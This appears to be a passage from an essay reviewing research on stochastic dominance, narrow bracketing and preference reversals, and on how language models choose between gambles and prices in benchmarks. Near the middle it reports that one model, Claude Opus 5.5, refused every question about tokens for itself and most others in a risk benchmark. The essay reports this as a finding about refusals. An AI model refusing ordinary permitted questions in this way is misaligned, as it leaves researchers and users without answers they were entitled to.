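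More reasoning reduced disagreement mainly by making the answers steadier. The part that random variation could explain, which is total disagreement minus the minimum, fell from 14.2 to 3.6 percentage points. The minimum, which random variation can't explain, fell by only about a fifth. Disagreement fell in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT. Longer visible answers can't be the whole reason, since Gemini's answers did not get longer at the highest reasoning setting.

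Ties may have inflated these figures. The researcher treated prices within 25 cents of each other as equal, and some pairs had nearly equal expected values. Suppose a model prices both gambles at $8 and always breaks the tie by choosing the one with the likelier prize. Its choices are consistent with its prices, but v is 0.5 and c is 1, so its total and minimum disagreement are both 50 per cent, and all of it counts as disagreement in the typical human direction. Reporting ties separately would show how much of the result came from them.

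On the eight dominance checks, choices and prices seldom disagreed. The models could therefore compare gambles in both formats, and the disagreements arose when they had to weigh a better chance against a larger prize. If a model gives more weight to probabilities when it chooses and to payoffs when it sets a price, its answers will conflict when one gamble has the better chance and the other has the larger prize. When one gamble is at least as good in both respects, the model will favour it in both formats.

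A model can thus pass every dominance check while using two incompatible ways of valuing gambles. However, the contrast between the two sets of pairs is imperfect, because eight pairs is a small sample and dominance always creates a difference in expected value, which makes ties and accidental reversals less likely. Low disagreement also doesn't imply a low violation rate, because a model that chose the dominated gamble and also priced it higher would show no disagreement.

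The researcher leaves three explanations open. The first is that the models' attention shifts between probabilities and payoffs, as psychologists have proposed for people. The models might instead switch between several ways of answering, each coherent, depending partly on how the question is worded. Or they might recognise a famous type of question and reproduce the pattern described in their training data. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of orderings often predicts models' choices better than a single one, which makes switching plausible, but their tasks included neither gambles nor prices. New gambles that don't resemble the published ones would be a good test of the memory explanation.

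Conflicts between prices and comparisons also occur when there is no risk. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models about flights, apartments and hotels on behalf of a user with stated preferences. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $1,700 for one apartment and $1,900 for another, and both are listed at $1,600. If asked what change in the second apartment's price would make the user indifferent between the two, the model should answer an increase of $200.

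Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to cancel out most random variation, and looked for the set of values that best fitted both kinds of answer. Large disagreements remained, particularly between the two kinds of question. Attitudes to risk can't explain these disagreements, because the questions involved no lotteries.

### Lists of sure amounts

A tester can find a selling price without asking for it by offering a choice between the gamble and each of a rising series of sure amounts. Economists call this a multiple price list. Suppose the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. A cautious person might choose the gamble over a sure 6 tokens but switch to the sure amount at 7, so their certainty equivalent is between 6 and 7 tokens.

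After switching, the chooser should take every higher sure amount too. Someone who takes a sure 7 over the gamble, but the gamble over a sure 8, has created another cycle:

8 tokens > 7 tokens > the gamble > 8 tokens.

The first step follows from dominance, since 8 tokens are better than 7. The other two steps are the chooser's answers. Neither answer is a dominated choice, because the gamble can pay more or less than either sure amount. The answers contradict dominance and transitivity taken together, so a critic could keep either principle by giving up the other. *Incoherent Values?* applies a test of the same form to language models' values. A model that prefers A to B should not prefer B to an improved version of A.

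Transitivity is unnecessary if the chooser receives the result of one row drawn at random. If the two rows are equally likely, the inconsistent answers give a half chance of 7 tokens and a half chance of playing the gamble. Swapping the answers gives a half chance of 8 tokens and the same half chance of playing the gamble, so the swapped answers dominate the original ones.

Random guesses rarely produce consistent answers across the list. Eleven sure amounts allow 2,048 patterns of answers, and only 12 are consistent: always taking the gamble, always taking the sure amount, or switching once from the gamble to the sure amount. But if the sure amount is always option A, a model that picks the same letter every time also produces a consistent pattern, and it looks extremely cautious or extremely reckless. Every row should therefore appear in both orders.

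Switching back and forth, or multiple switching, can also be accidental. Suppose a chooser values the gamble at 7.5 tokens and picks the wrong option 40 per cent of the time when the sure amount is 7 or 8. If the two mistakes are independent, the chooser makes both, and so completes the cycle, in 16 per cent of lists.

If the tester repeats each question many times, the share of answers that take the sure amount should still rise as that amount increases. Independent noise can't reverse this. Switching between attitudes to risk can't either, unless the size of the sure amount changes how often the model adopts each attitude. With 50 answers per amount, a drop from 40 to 30 per cent is well within sampling error. A drop of 20 points would be fairly good evidence of a stable contradiction.

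### One gamble across generations of GPT

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at the think tank Rethink Priorities asked language models to choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times, fitted a curve to the share of sure choices, and took the amount at which the curve crossed 50 per cent as the certainty equivalent.

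None of the eleven choices contains an option that is dominated at first order. A sure amount of 10 tokens or more dominates the gamble at second order, so taking the gamble over a sure 12 could indicate risk-seeking. When the sure amount is between 5 and 9 tokens, neither order of dominance ranks the options.

For full-size GPT models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the last figure as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble's expected value is 10. A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens, but a sure 10 over the gamble, is scored at the midpoint, about 9.5. A risk-neutral chooser could get this score because it is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10. The list of sure amounts is too coarse to distinguish it from a slightly cautious chooser who valued the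 gamble at 9.2, who would get the same score.

The smaller GPT models changed less regularly from version to version. GPT-5.4 nano was quite cautious, at 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of risk neutrality.

Newer models also gave steadier answers. Mikaelson and colleagues measured this by the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent, so a larger number means less stability. It was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. They describe Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models", but its standard deviation was the largest of the four. Opus 5's certainty equivalent also changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts, while those of the other three did not change.

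The researchers suggest that both trends occur because newer models increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the highest. A calculation gives the same answer regardless of how the question is worded. Earlier GPT models were also closer to neutrality when the format made the calculation easier, for example when the prompt asked them to explain their reasoning.

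In another part of the study, four of nine models gave nearly the same answers whether they chose for themselves, for a person or for another AI. The other five were most cautious when choosing for a person. The next table shows the certainty equivalents of two models from each group.

| Model | Choosing for itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
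| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave up about a fifth of the gamble's expected value to protect a person from risk. Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 more realistic scenarios, while most of the other models stayed close to expected value in nearly all of them.

The models' written explanations suggest that older models could already calculate expected values. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify 13,538 replies that departed from expected value. Most models had stated an expected value in at least 93 per cent of these replies, and it was rarely wrong. But older models more often chose against that value because of the story in the prompt. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35 per cent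 for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. These explanations may not show how the models reached their answers.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused every question about tokens for itself and 69 per cent of those about tokens for a person. On questions about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89 per cent of the time if the gamble came first and 1 per cent if the sure option did. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the refusals as extreme risk aversion in one passage, but they also suspect that the wording triggered them. Refusals are weak evidence about the model's attitude to risk because they don't show which option it would have taken.

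The researchers excluded some of the data most useful for a dominance test. A certainty equivalent makes sense only if the share of sure choices rises with the sure amount, so they filtered out curves that failed this condition. Qwen3-8B's curve failed, for example, in a version where the tokens determined how strongly an AI would be steered towards helpfulness. Across seven model families, the number of unusable curves fell from 16 in the older models to 6 in the newer ones. Some of these failures may be the kind of contradiction that a list can reveal. Reporting them as a separate violation rate would turn the benchmark into a dominance test without any new questions.

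### Reasoning and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) also found that some models behave much like expected-value calculators. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles in many versions, varying the order, the framing as gains or losses, and the kind of explanation requested. They measured how closely each model's choices correlated with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff.

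The models formed two groups. The correlation with the imaginary chooser was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models in the study, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also much more sensitive to order and framing. For people it was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles where people tend to depart from expected value. The study used only three underlying pairs of gambles, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

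In a closer comparison using open-weight models, an ordinary Qwen2.5 7B model behaved like the conversational group, while a version trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the other group. Ge and colleagues found similar splits in other model families and concluded that mathematical training is a key difference. This fits the GPT results from Rethink Priorities, where newer models moved towards expected value even though the researchers had turned off hidden reasoning. Models were typically closest to expected value when asked for a one-sentence justification rather than a mathematical one.

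Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a history of past payoffs. All the leading models then moved away from expected value, the conversational models by a large amount and the reasoning models usually only slightly. A 0.7 chance of $100 dominates a 0.6 chance of $100, but in random histories of 20 draws each, the worse lottery has more wins about a fifth of the time. A model given only the histories has no evidence that they are misleading, so the tester has to check dominance on the payoffs shown.

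### Why a near-zero violation rate is ambiguous

A model that calculates expected values correctly and acts on them never violates first-order dominance. It also sets the higher price on the dominating lottery and switches only once in a list. We would therefore expect a near-zero violation rate from a model that does arithmetic on the numbers in the prompt, but also from one with a stable preference for more money, whatever its attitude to risk. The perfect portfolio scores are ambiguous in the same way, since a model could get them just by comparing the displayed figures.

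The difference matters when the displayed numbers leave out something important. Suppose a user needs 7 tokens to pay a fee and has no use for any more. Two models can both pass an ordinary dominance test and still choose differently here. One that only calculates expected values takes the 20-or-0 gamble over a sure 7, while one that serves the user's goal takes the sure 7 because it is certain to cover the fee.

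Mikaelson and colleagues tested scenarios with such thresholds, where a low result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank. The choices departed from expected value but barely changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. Stable choices can therefore come from a firm rule about avoiding disaster as well as from a calculation.

Larger stakes can also separate the two. In another part of the benchmark, the prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so the models did not need to calculate it. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected value was $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8 per cent less than the expected value to avoid the gamble. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about 15 per cent less, and Sonnet 5 about 24 per cent less. A model that always valued gambles at their expected value would be risk-neutral at every scale, so even GPT-5.6's near-perfect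 record with tokens does not show that it follows this rule in general. Dominance checks at both scales would probably have missed the change, because a more cautious model still prefers the dominating lottery.

Sometimes a model may not want more of what the lottery offers. In one scenario, Opus 5 could let an AI make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of 10 or 80. It chose the sure 14, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake. If the sure option had been 10, the gamble would have dominated it in the number of independent decisions, and choosing the 10 would have counted as a violation. But a model that wanted more human oversight would have made no mistake by choosing it.

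Cautious answers are also hard to interpret. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected payoff is infinite, but people typically offer only a small sum to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the game to 28 models in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. They warn that cautious-looking answers don't necessarily come from the same decision process as people's. A low offer could reflect a dislike of risk, doubt that anyone could pay the largest prizes, or a memory of the textbook discussion.

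Tests of other principles can detect problems that a dominance test misses. One such principle is independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leave their ranking unchanged. A rank-dependent chooser, who weights cumulative probabilities, can violate independence while always respecting dominance. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that tested the axioms behind expected utility, including independence and transitivity. They found widespread violations, though fewer in models that used additional reasoning.

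## Two decisions that are dominated only when combined

A chooser can avoid every dominated option and still end up with a dominated lottery, because the payoffs of separate decisions add up. The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to look at two decisions together and then make both.

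| Decision | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Win $240 | 25% chance of winning $1,000, otherwise nothing |
| Losses | Lose $750 | 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing |

Neither decision contains a dominated option. But there are four ways to combine the answers, and one of them is a mistake.

| Combination | Total payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and loss gamble | 25% chance of +$240, 75% chance of −$760 | −$510 |
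| Gain gamble and sure loss | 25% chance of +$250, 75% chance of −$750 | −$500 |
| Sure gain and sure loss | −$510 for certain | −$510 |
| Both gambles, drawn independently | 6.25% chance of +$1,000, 37.5% chance of $0, 56.25% chance of −$1,000 | −$500 |

Taking the sure gain and the loss gamble gives the same lottery as taking the gain gamble and the sure loss, except that every outcome is $10 lower, so nobody who wants more money could prefer the first pair.

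Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, use the term narrow bracketing for evaluating decisions separately when only their combined result matters. They report that 73 per cent of participants in the 1981 study chose the dominated combination when the stakes were large and hypothetical, and 60 per cent did when the stakes were small and real.

Prospect theory predicts this choice because it assumes people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Suppose the value of a gain is its amount raised to the power 0.88, the value of a loss mirrors this, and the chooser uses the true probabilities. The gain gamble is worth as much as a sure $207, so the chooser takes the sure $240. The loss gamble is as bad as a sure loss of $721, so the chooser prefers it to a sure loss of $750.

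### Which narrow bracketers are at risk

The mistake does not require losses, or any liking for risk. Consider a cautious chooser whose utility is the square root of the payoff, and who faces these two decisions:

- a sure $30, or an even chance of $0 or $100;
- a sure $345, or an even chance of $300 or $400.

The chooser values the $0-or-$100 gamble at $25 and takes the sure $30. They value the $300-or-$400 gamble at about $348 and take it over the sure $345. Together, these choices pay $330 or $430 with equal probability. The opposite choices would have paid $345 or $445, so the chooser has given up $15 for certain.

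The combined choice is dominated because the chooser's risk premium changed. The risk premium is the difference between a lottery's expected value and its certainty equivalent, or how much the chooser would give up on average to avoid the risk. The premium is $25 for the gamble between $0 and $100 but less than $2 for the gamble between $300 and $400, although the spread is the same. The chooser therefore pays $20 to avoid one risk, then keeps an identical one that they could have avoided for $5.

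Rabin and Weizsäcker prove a general version of this result. If adding the same amount of money to every payoff of a lottery changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium by more than some sum δ, there is a pair of independent decisions, each with two options, in which the bracketer chooses a combination that is dominated by δ. This means that another available combination is at least as good as the chosen one plus a sure payment of δ. The proof assumes that the bracketer prefers more money to less and has a certainty equivalent for every lottery, but it does not assume expected utility. The 1981 problem has the same structure, since subtracting $1,000 from both payoffs of the gain gamble gives the loss gamble.

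To be safe, a narrow bracketer needs a risk premium that stays the same when all the payoffs rise or fall by a fixed amount. Among people who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) have this property. For a risk averter, the CARA utility function is

u(x) = −e^(−rx),

where r measures risk aversion. Adding an amount k to every payoff multiplies every utility by the same factor, e^(−rk), so it raises the certainty equivalent by exactly k.

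The formula also shows why a CARA chooser can make the two decisions separately. If X and Y are independent, the expected value of e^(−r(X + Y)) is the expected value of e^(−rX) multiplied by that of e^(−rY). A CARA chooser who picks the best option in each decision therefore also picks the best combination, which cannot be dominated. Risk neutrality is the limiting case as r approaches zero, so a model that always maximises expected value also avoids dominated combinations.

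Few people fit this description. Economists widely agree that CARA is not the best description of people's attitudes to risk, and most evidence suggests that absolute risk aversion falls as the amounts rise, as it does for the square-root chooser. Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider a chooser who gives some weight to the utility of the total and the rest to the utility of each decision by itself. If the utility function is not CARA, some pair of decisions will lead this chooser to a dominated combination, however small the weight on separate decisions.

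### How often people choose the dominated combination

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the 1981 problem with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. When they used real money, with the original dollar amounts converted to pounds and divided by a hundred, 28 per cent of 53 participants chose the dominated combination. The share was 34 per cent when the small amounts were hypothetical and 54 per cent when the hypothetical amounts were a hundred times larger.

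Someone who answered both questions at random would choose the dominated combination 25 per cent of the time, so 28 per cent proves little by itself. The evidence for narrow bracketing comes from another group of 45 people, none of whom picked the dominated combination when they saw all four with the payoffs already added up.

A representative sample of Americans answered the 1981 problem and three new ones in a survey with hypothetical payoffs. In the new problems, every gamble was 50-50, and the mistake cost an average of $50 or $75 instead of $10.

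| Dominated combination | Combination that dominates it | Chosen when the decisions were separate | Chosen when the payoffs were added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$240 (25%) or −$760 (75%) | +$250 (25%) or −$750 (75%) | 66% | 6% |
| −$1,000 or $0 | −$1,000 or +$100 | 50% | 29% |
| +$500 or +$1,500 | +$500 or +$1,600 | 50% | Not tested |
| −$700 or +$950 | −$550 or +$950 | 40% | 3% |

Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for the 29 per cent. The dominance is obvious once the payoffs are added up, and in the other two problems they tested both ways, adding them up removed nearly all the violations.

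They also fitted a statistical model in which some people consider the total and others consider each decision alone, and estimated that about 89 per cent of decisions came from narrow bracketing. That estimate depends on the strong assumption that everyone has the same utility function. A weaker but safer result, which allows people's preferences to differ in any way, comes from comparing two groups in the survey that faced the same possible combinations, presented differently. At most a third of their choices could have come from people who considered the total and wanted more money.

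Neither education nor skill at mathematics made a significant difference to the violation rate, but in Birnbaum's internet study of split gambles, better-educated people made fewer mistakes. Adding $240 to −$1,000 is easy, so people probably have trouble because they don't realise they need to do it.

### When the risks are related

CARA keeps a narrow bracketer from choosing dominated combinations only if the risks are independent. Suppose two investments each pay $0 or $100 on the same coin toss, one paying on heads and the other on tails. Together they pay exactly $100. A CARA chooser who considers each investment separately and values it at $40 would take a sure $45 instead of each one, giving up a certain $100 for a certain $90.

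Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a person who groups several sources of income, such as a salary, investments and rent, into brackets. The person uses expected utility to work out the certainty equivalent of the total income in each bracket, then adds up the results. Such a person respects dominance in every case only if their preferences are the same as those of someone who applies expected utility to total income. Any bracketing that affects choices therefore violates dominance in some cases, even if the person considers some of the sources together.

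A risk-neutral person can still evaluate each source separately, because the expected value of the total is the sum of the sources' expected values. Separate evaluations therefore give the same answer as a single evaluation of the total.

When all the income sources are independent, Ke and Zhang find the same exception as Rabin and Weizsäcker. People with CARA preferences can use any brackets without violating dominance, as long as they use the same utility function in every bracket. The theorem applies only to people who evaluate brackets as Ke and Zhang describe, but that includes the ordinary narrow bracketer who maximises expected utility in each decision.

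Merging brackets helps only with the sources that are merged. A person who considers all their investments together but their insurance separately can choose well among investments and still choose a dominated combination of investments and insurance.

### A shopping question for language models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 16 questions from the psychology literature. The question labelled "narrow framing" comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, as does the pair of gambles, but it is a different problem.

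In one scenario, the model is asked to imagine buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15. The salesman says another branch, five minutes' drive away, is selling the calculator for $10. In the other scenario, the jacket costs $15 and the calculator costs $125, or $120 at the other branch. Both scenarios include the question, "Would you make the trip to the other store?" People tend to make the trip for the cheap calculator but not for the expensive one, although the trip saves $5 either way.

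The table gives the results for the four main models, each of which answered 100 times.

| Model | Rational | Human-like | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A consistent shopper could make both trips or neither. If both patterns counted as rational, Claude 3 Opus must have made the trip only for the expensive calculator in all 100 runs, which would be strange. More likely, only one of the consistent patterns counted as rational and Claude gave the other.

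None of these answers is a dominance violation. The question involves no lotteries, and the models were told to treat each scenario as completely separate. Even if both shopping trips were real, a model that made only one would save $5 for five minutes of driving, whichever trip it chose. The human-like answer values five minutes inconsistently, but it leaves the shopper no worse off than the reverse answer would. The item would become a dominance test if both trips were real and the expensive calculator were $6 cheaper at the other branch. A model that made only the trip for the cheap calculator would then save $5 when it could have saved $6 for the same amount of driving.

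Another of the 16 questions provides more evidence on dominated combinations. In the first scenario, the model has just received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 and an even chance of winning $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the sure gain in the first scenario and the gamble in the second in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option in both scenarios every time.

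If the payoffs of these two decisions were added together, the sure gain and the loss gamble would give an even chance of winning or losing $500. The opposite choices would give the same chances, so neither pair would dominate the other. But if the sure gain were $490, a model that made the same choices would have an even chance of winning $490 or losing $510, and the opposite choices would be $10 better. Bini and colleagues did not test that version, so their results show only that three of the four models had the attitudes to risk that make this mistake possible. All four models are from 2023 or 2024, and many recent models choose much more like expected-value maximisers.

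Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' answers. Telling them to think like "a rational investor who makes decisions using the 'expected utility' framework" raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points, averaged over twelve models and six questions about preferences, including the shopping question. They compared two longer prompts with this one-sentence instruction, but only on three questions about prospect theory. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no significant effect, and adding a summary of human biases, with a warning to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

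Even a better prompt of this kind would not prevent dominated combinations. The square-root chooser maximised expected utility in each decision and still lost $15. The four-step procedure comes closer to solving the problem because it has the model include existing wealth in every outcome, but existing wealth does not include the result of another decision that is still open.

### Systems that answer one request at a time

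An AI system that handles each request in a new session, with no record of the others, has to bracket narrowly. Suppose a company makes its financial decisions with such a system, which has the square-root chooser's attitude to risk. One department asks whether to take $30 or an even chance of $0 or $100, and another asks whether to take $345 or an even chance of $300 or $400. Each of the system's answers is defensible, but together they leave the company $15 worse off than the opposite answers would. A test of single choices can't detect this, because neither request contains a dominated option, so every possible answer passes.

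Position bias and prompt format can cause the same loss. For example, Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by 1.46 tokens between two prompt formats that Mikaelson and colleagues used. If a user makes two requests about identical, independent gambles, one in each format, the model could accept a sure amount in place of one gamble but turn down up to 1.46 tokens more for the other.

Remembering earlier choices does not always prevent a system from choosing a dominated combination. In the 1981 pair, suppose the system has already taken the sure $240 when it faces the choice between losses. Its options are now a total loss of $510 or a lottery that either gains $240 or loses $760. Neither dominates the other, so the system can take the lottery without making a dominated choice at that point. The better combination is no longer available because it required the gain gamble. To avoid this,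 the system would have had to know about the second decision before making the first, or follow a rule that works for any sequence of independent decisions, such as maximising expected value. Seeing both decisions at once is not always enough either, since some of Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants chose the dominated combination after reading both.

A tester can measure how often a model chooses the dominated combination by presenting the same two questions in three ways: in separate sessions, together in one prompt, and as a single choice among the four combined lotteries. Every version should say that the payoffs go to the same person and add up. When the sessions are independent, the tester can multiply the rates of the two separate choices. For example, a model that takes the sure gain 90 per cent of the time and the loss gamble 80 per cent of the time produces the dominated combination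 72 per cent of the time. A much lower rate with both questions in one prompt would show that the model adds up the payoffs when it can. If the rate is high even for the combined lotteries, the model violates dominance even when the payoffs are already added up.

The tester can also look for weak points without guessing which pairs of decisions to use. The tester measures the model's certainty equivalent for one gamble, then measures it again after adding various fixed amounts to all the payoffs. Each measurement gives a risk premium, which is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. The difference between the largest and smallest risk premiums is roughly the most that a user could lose for certain on one pair of decisions built from that gamble.

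Repeated caution can be expensive even when it doesn't violate dominance. Suppose the system makes 100 choices for the same client, each time taking a sure $40 instead of an even chance of $0 or $100. The client gets $4,000. The gambles would have paid $5,000 on average, with less than a 2 per cent chance of paying under $4,000. The total from the gambles doesn't dominate the $4,000, because all 100 could pay nothing, but few clients would want to give up $1,000 on average to avoid such a small risk.

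### Background risk

Besides the risk from other decisions, a client may face background risk from an uncertain salary, a house that could change in value, or a business that might fail. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz, 2020) proves that if one lottery has a higher expected value than another, there is always some independent risk that, when added to both, makes the first lottery dominate the second at first order.

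For example, neither a sure $40 nor an even chance of $0 or $100 dominates the other. Suppose the client's other income is uncertain and follows a double exponential distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $212. This distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the bell curve. The chances are then as follows.

| Total amount | Chance of this much or less with the gamble | Chance of this much or less with the sure $40 |
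|---|---|---|
| −$200 | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| $0 | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| $50 | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| $100 | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| $300 | 90.0% | 91.2% |

The gamble has the lower chance in every row and at every other amount. Anyone with this background risk who wants more money should therefore take the gamble, however cautious they are. For background risk with this type of distribution, the gamble dominates once the standard deviation reaches about $172.

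The result depends on the tails of the background risk. If the background risk has a worst possible value, the gamble can never dominate, because the client could get that value and win nothing, while the sure $40 would always leave them at least $40 above it. The gamble also fails to dominate if the background risk is normally distributed, however large its standard deviation.

For a chooser with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), independent background risk multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same factor. CARA choosers with r above about 0.0082 prefer the sure $40, so they would still prefer it with the background risk added. The gamble can dominate only if the background risk gives all these choosers an expected utility of minus infinity whichever option they take. The double exponential distribution does this when its standard deviation is large enough, but the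 bell curve never does.

*Exceeding Expectations*, by Tarsney, builds a general theory of choice on results of this type. He proposes that an option is irrational only if another available option stochastically dominates it. This rule permits a wide range of choices, including extremely cautious ones, when there is no background risk, but with enough background risk it requires many of the same choices as maximising expected value. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total amount of good in the world faces enormous background uncertainty, because they know so little about how much good there is already.

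His rule still does not require people to take tiny chances of huge rewards. With the background risk in the table, no lottery with less than about a 0.66 per cent chance of winning anything dominates a sure $1, whatever the prize. Someone maximizing expected value would have to choose the lottery if the prize were big enough, even at odds of one in a trillion. More background risk lowers the threshold but never removes it.

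The main objection is that too much depends on remote possibilities. Changing only a person's small chance of losing millions for unrelated reasons can create or destroy dominance, yet that chance seems to have little to do with whether they may refuse a bet over $100. The theorem shows only that some suitable background risk exists for each pair of lotteries, not that anyone faces it. The objection is strong for ordinary financial decisions, because people's assets or bankruptcy law usually limit their losses. It is weaker against Tarsney's main case, where the total good in the world has no obvious lower limit.

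Adding an independent background risk to both options preserves any first-order ranking, so a choice that violates dominance in a test of single choices still violates it when the client also bears that risk. But a model can pass such a test by choosing an option that is dominated once the client's other risks are included. If those risks are related to the lotteries, as with fire insurance, a sensible choice can also fail the test.

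A tester can avoid both problems by stating in the prompt either that the client has nothing else at risk or exactly what else is at risk. If something else is at risk, the program that checks for dominance should list every combination of payoffs with its joint probability, add up the payoffs in each combination, and compare the resulting lotteries. Two decisions with two options each produce only four lotteries.
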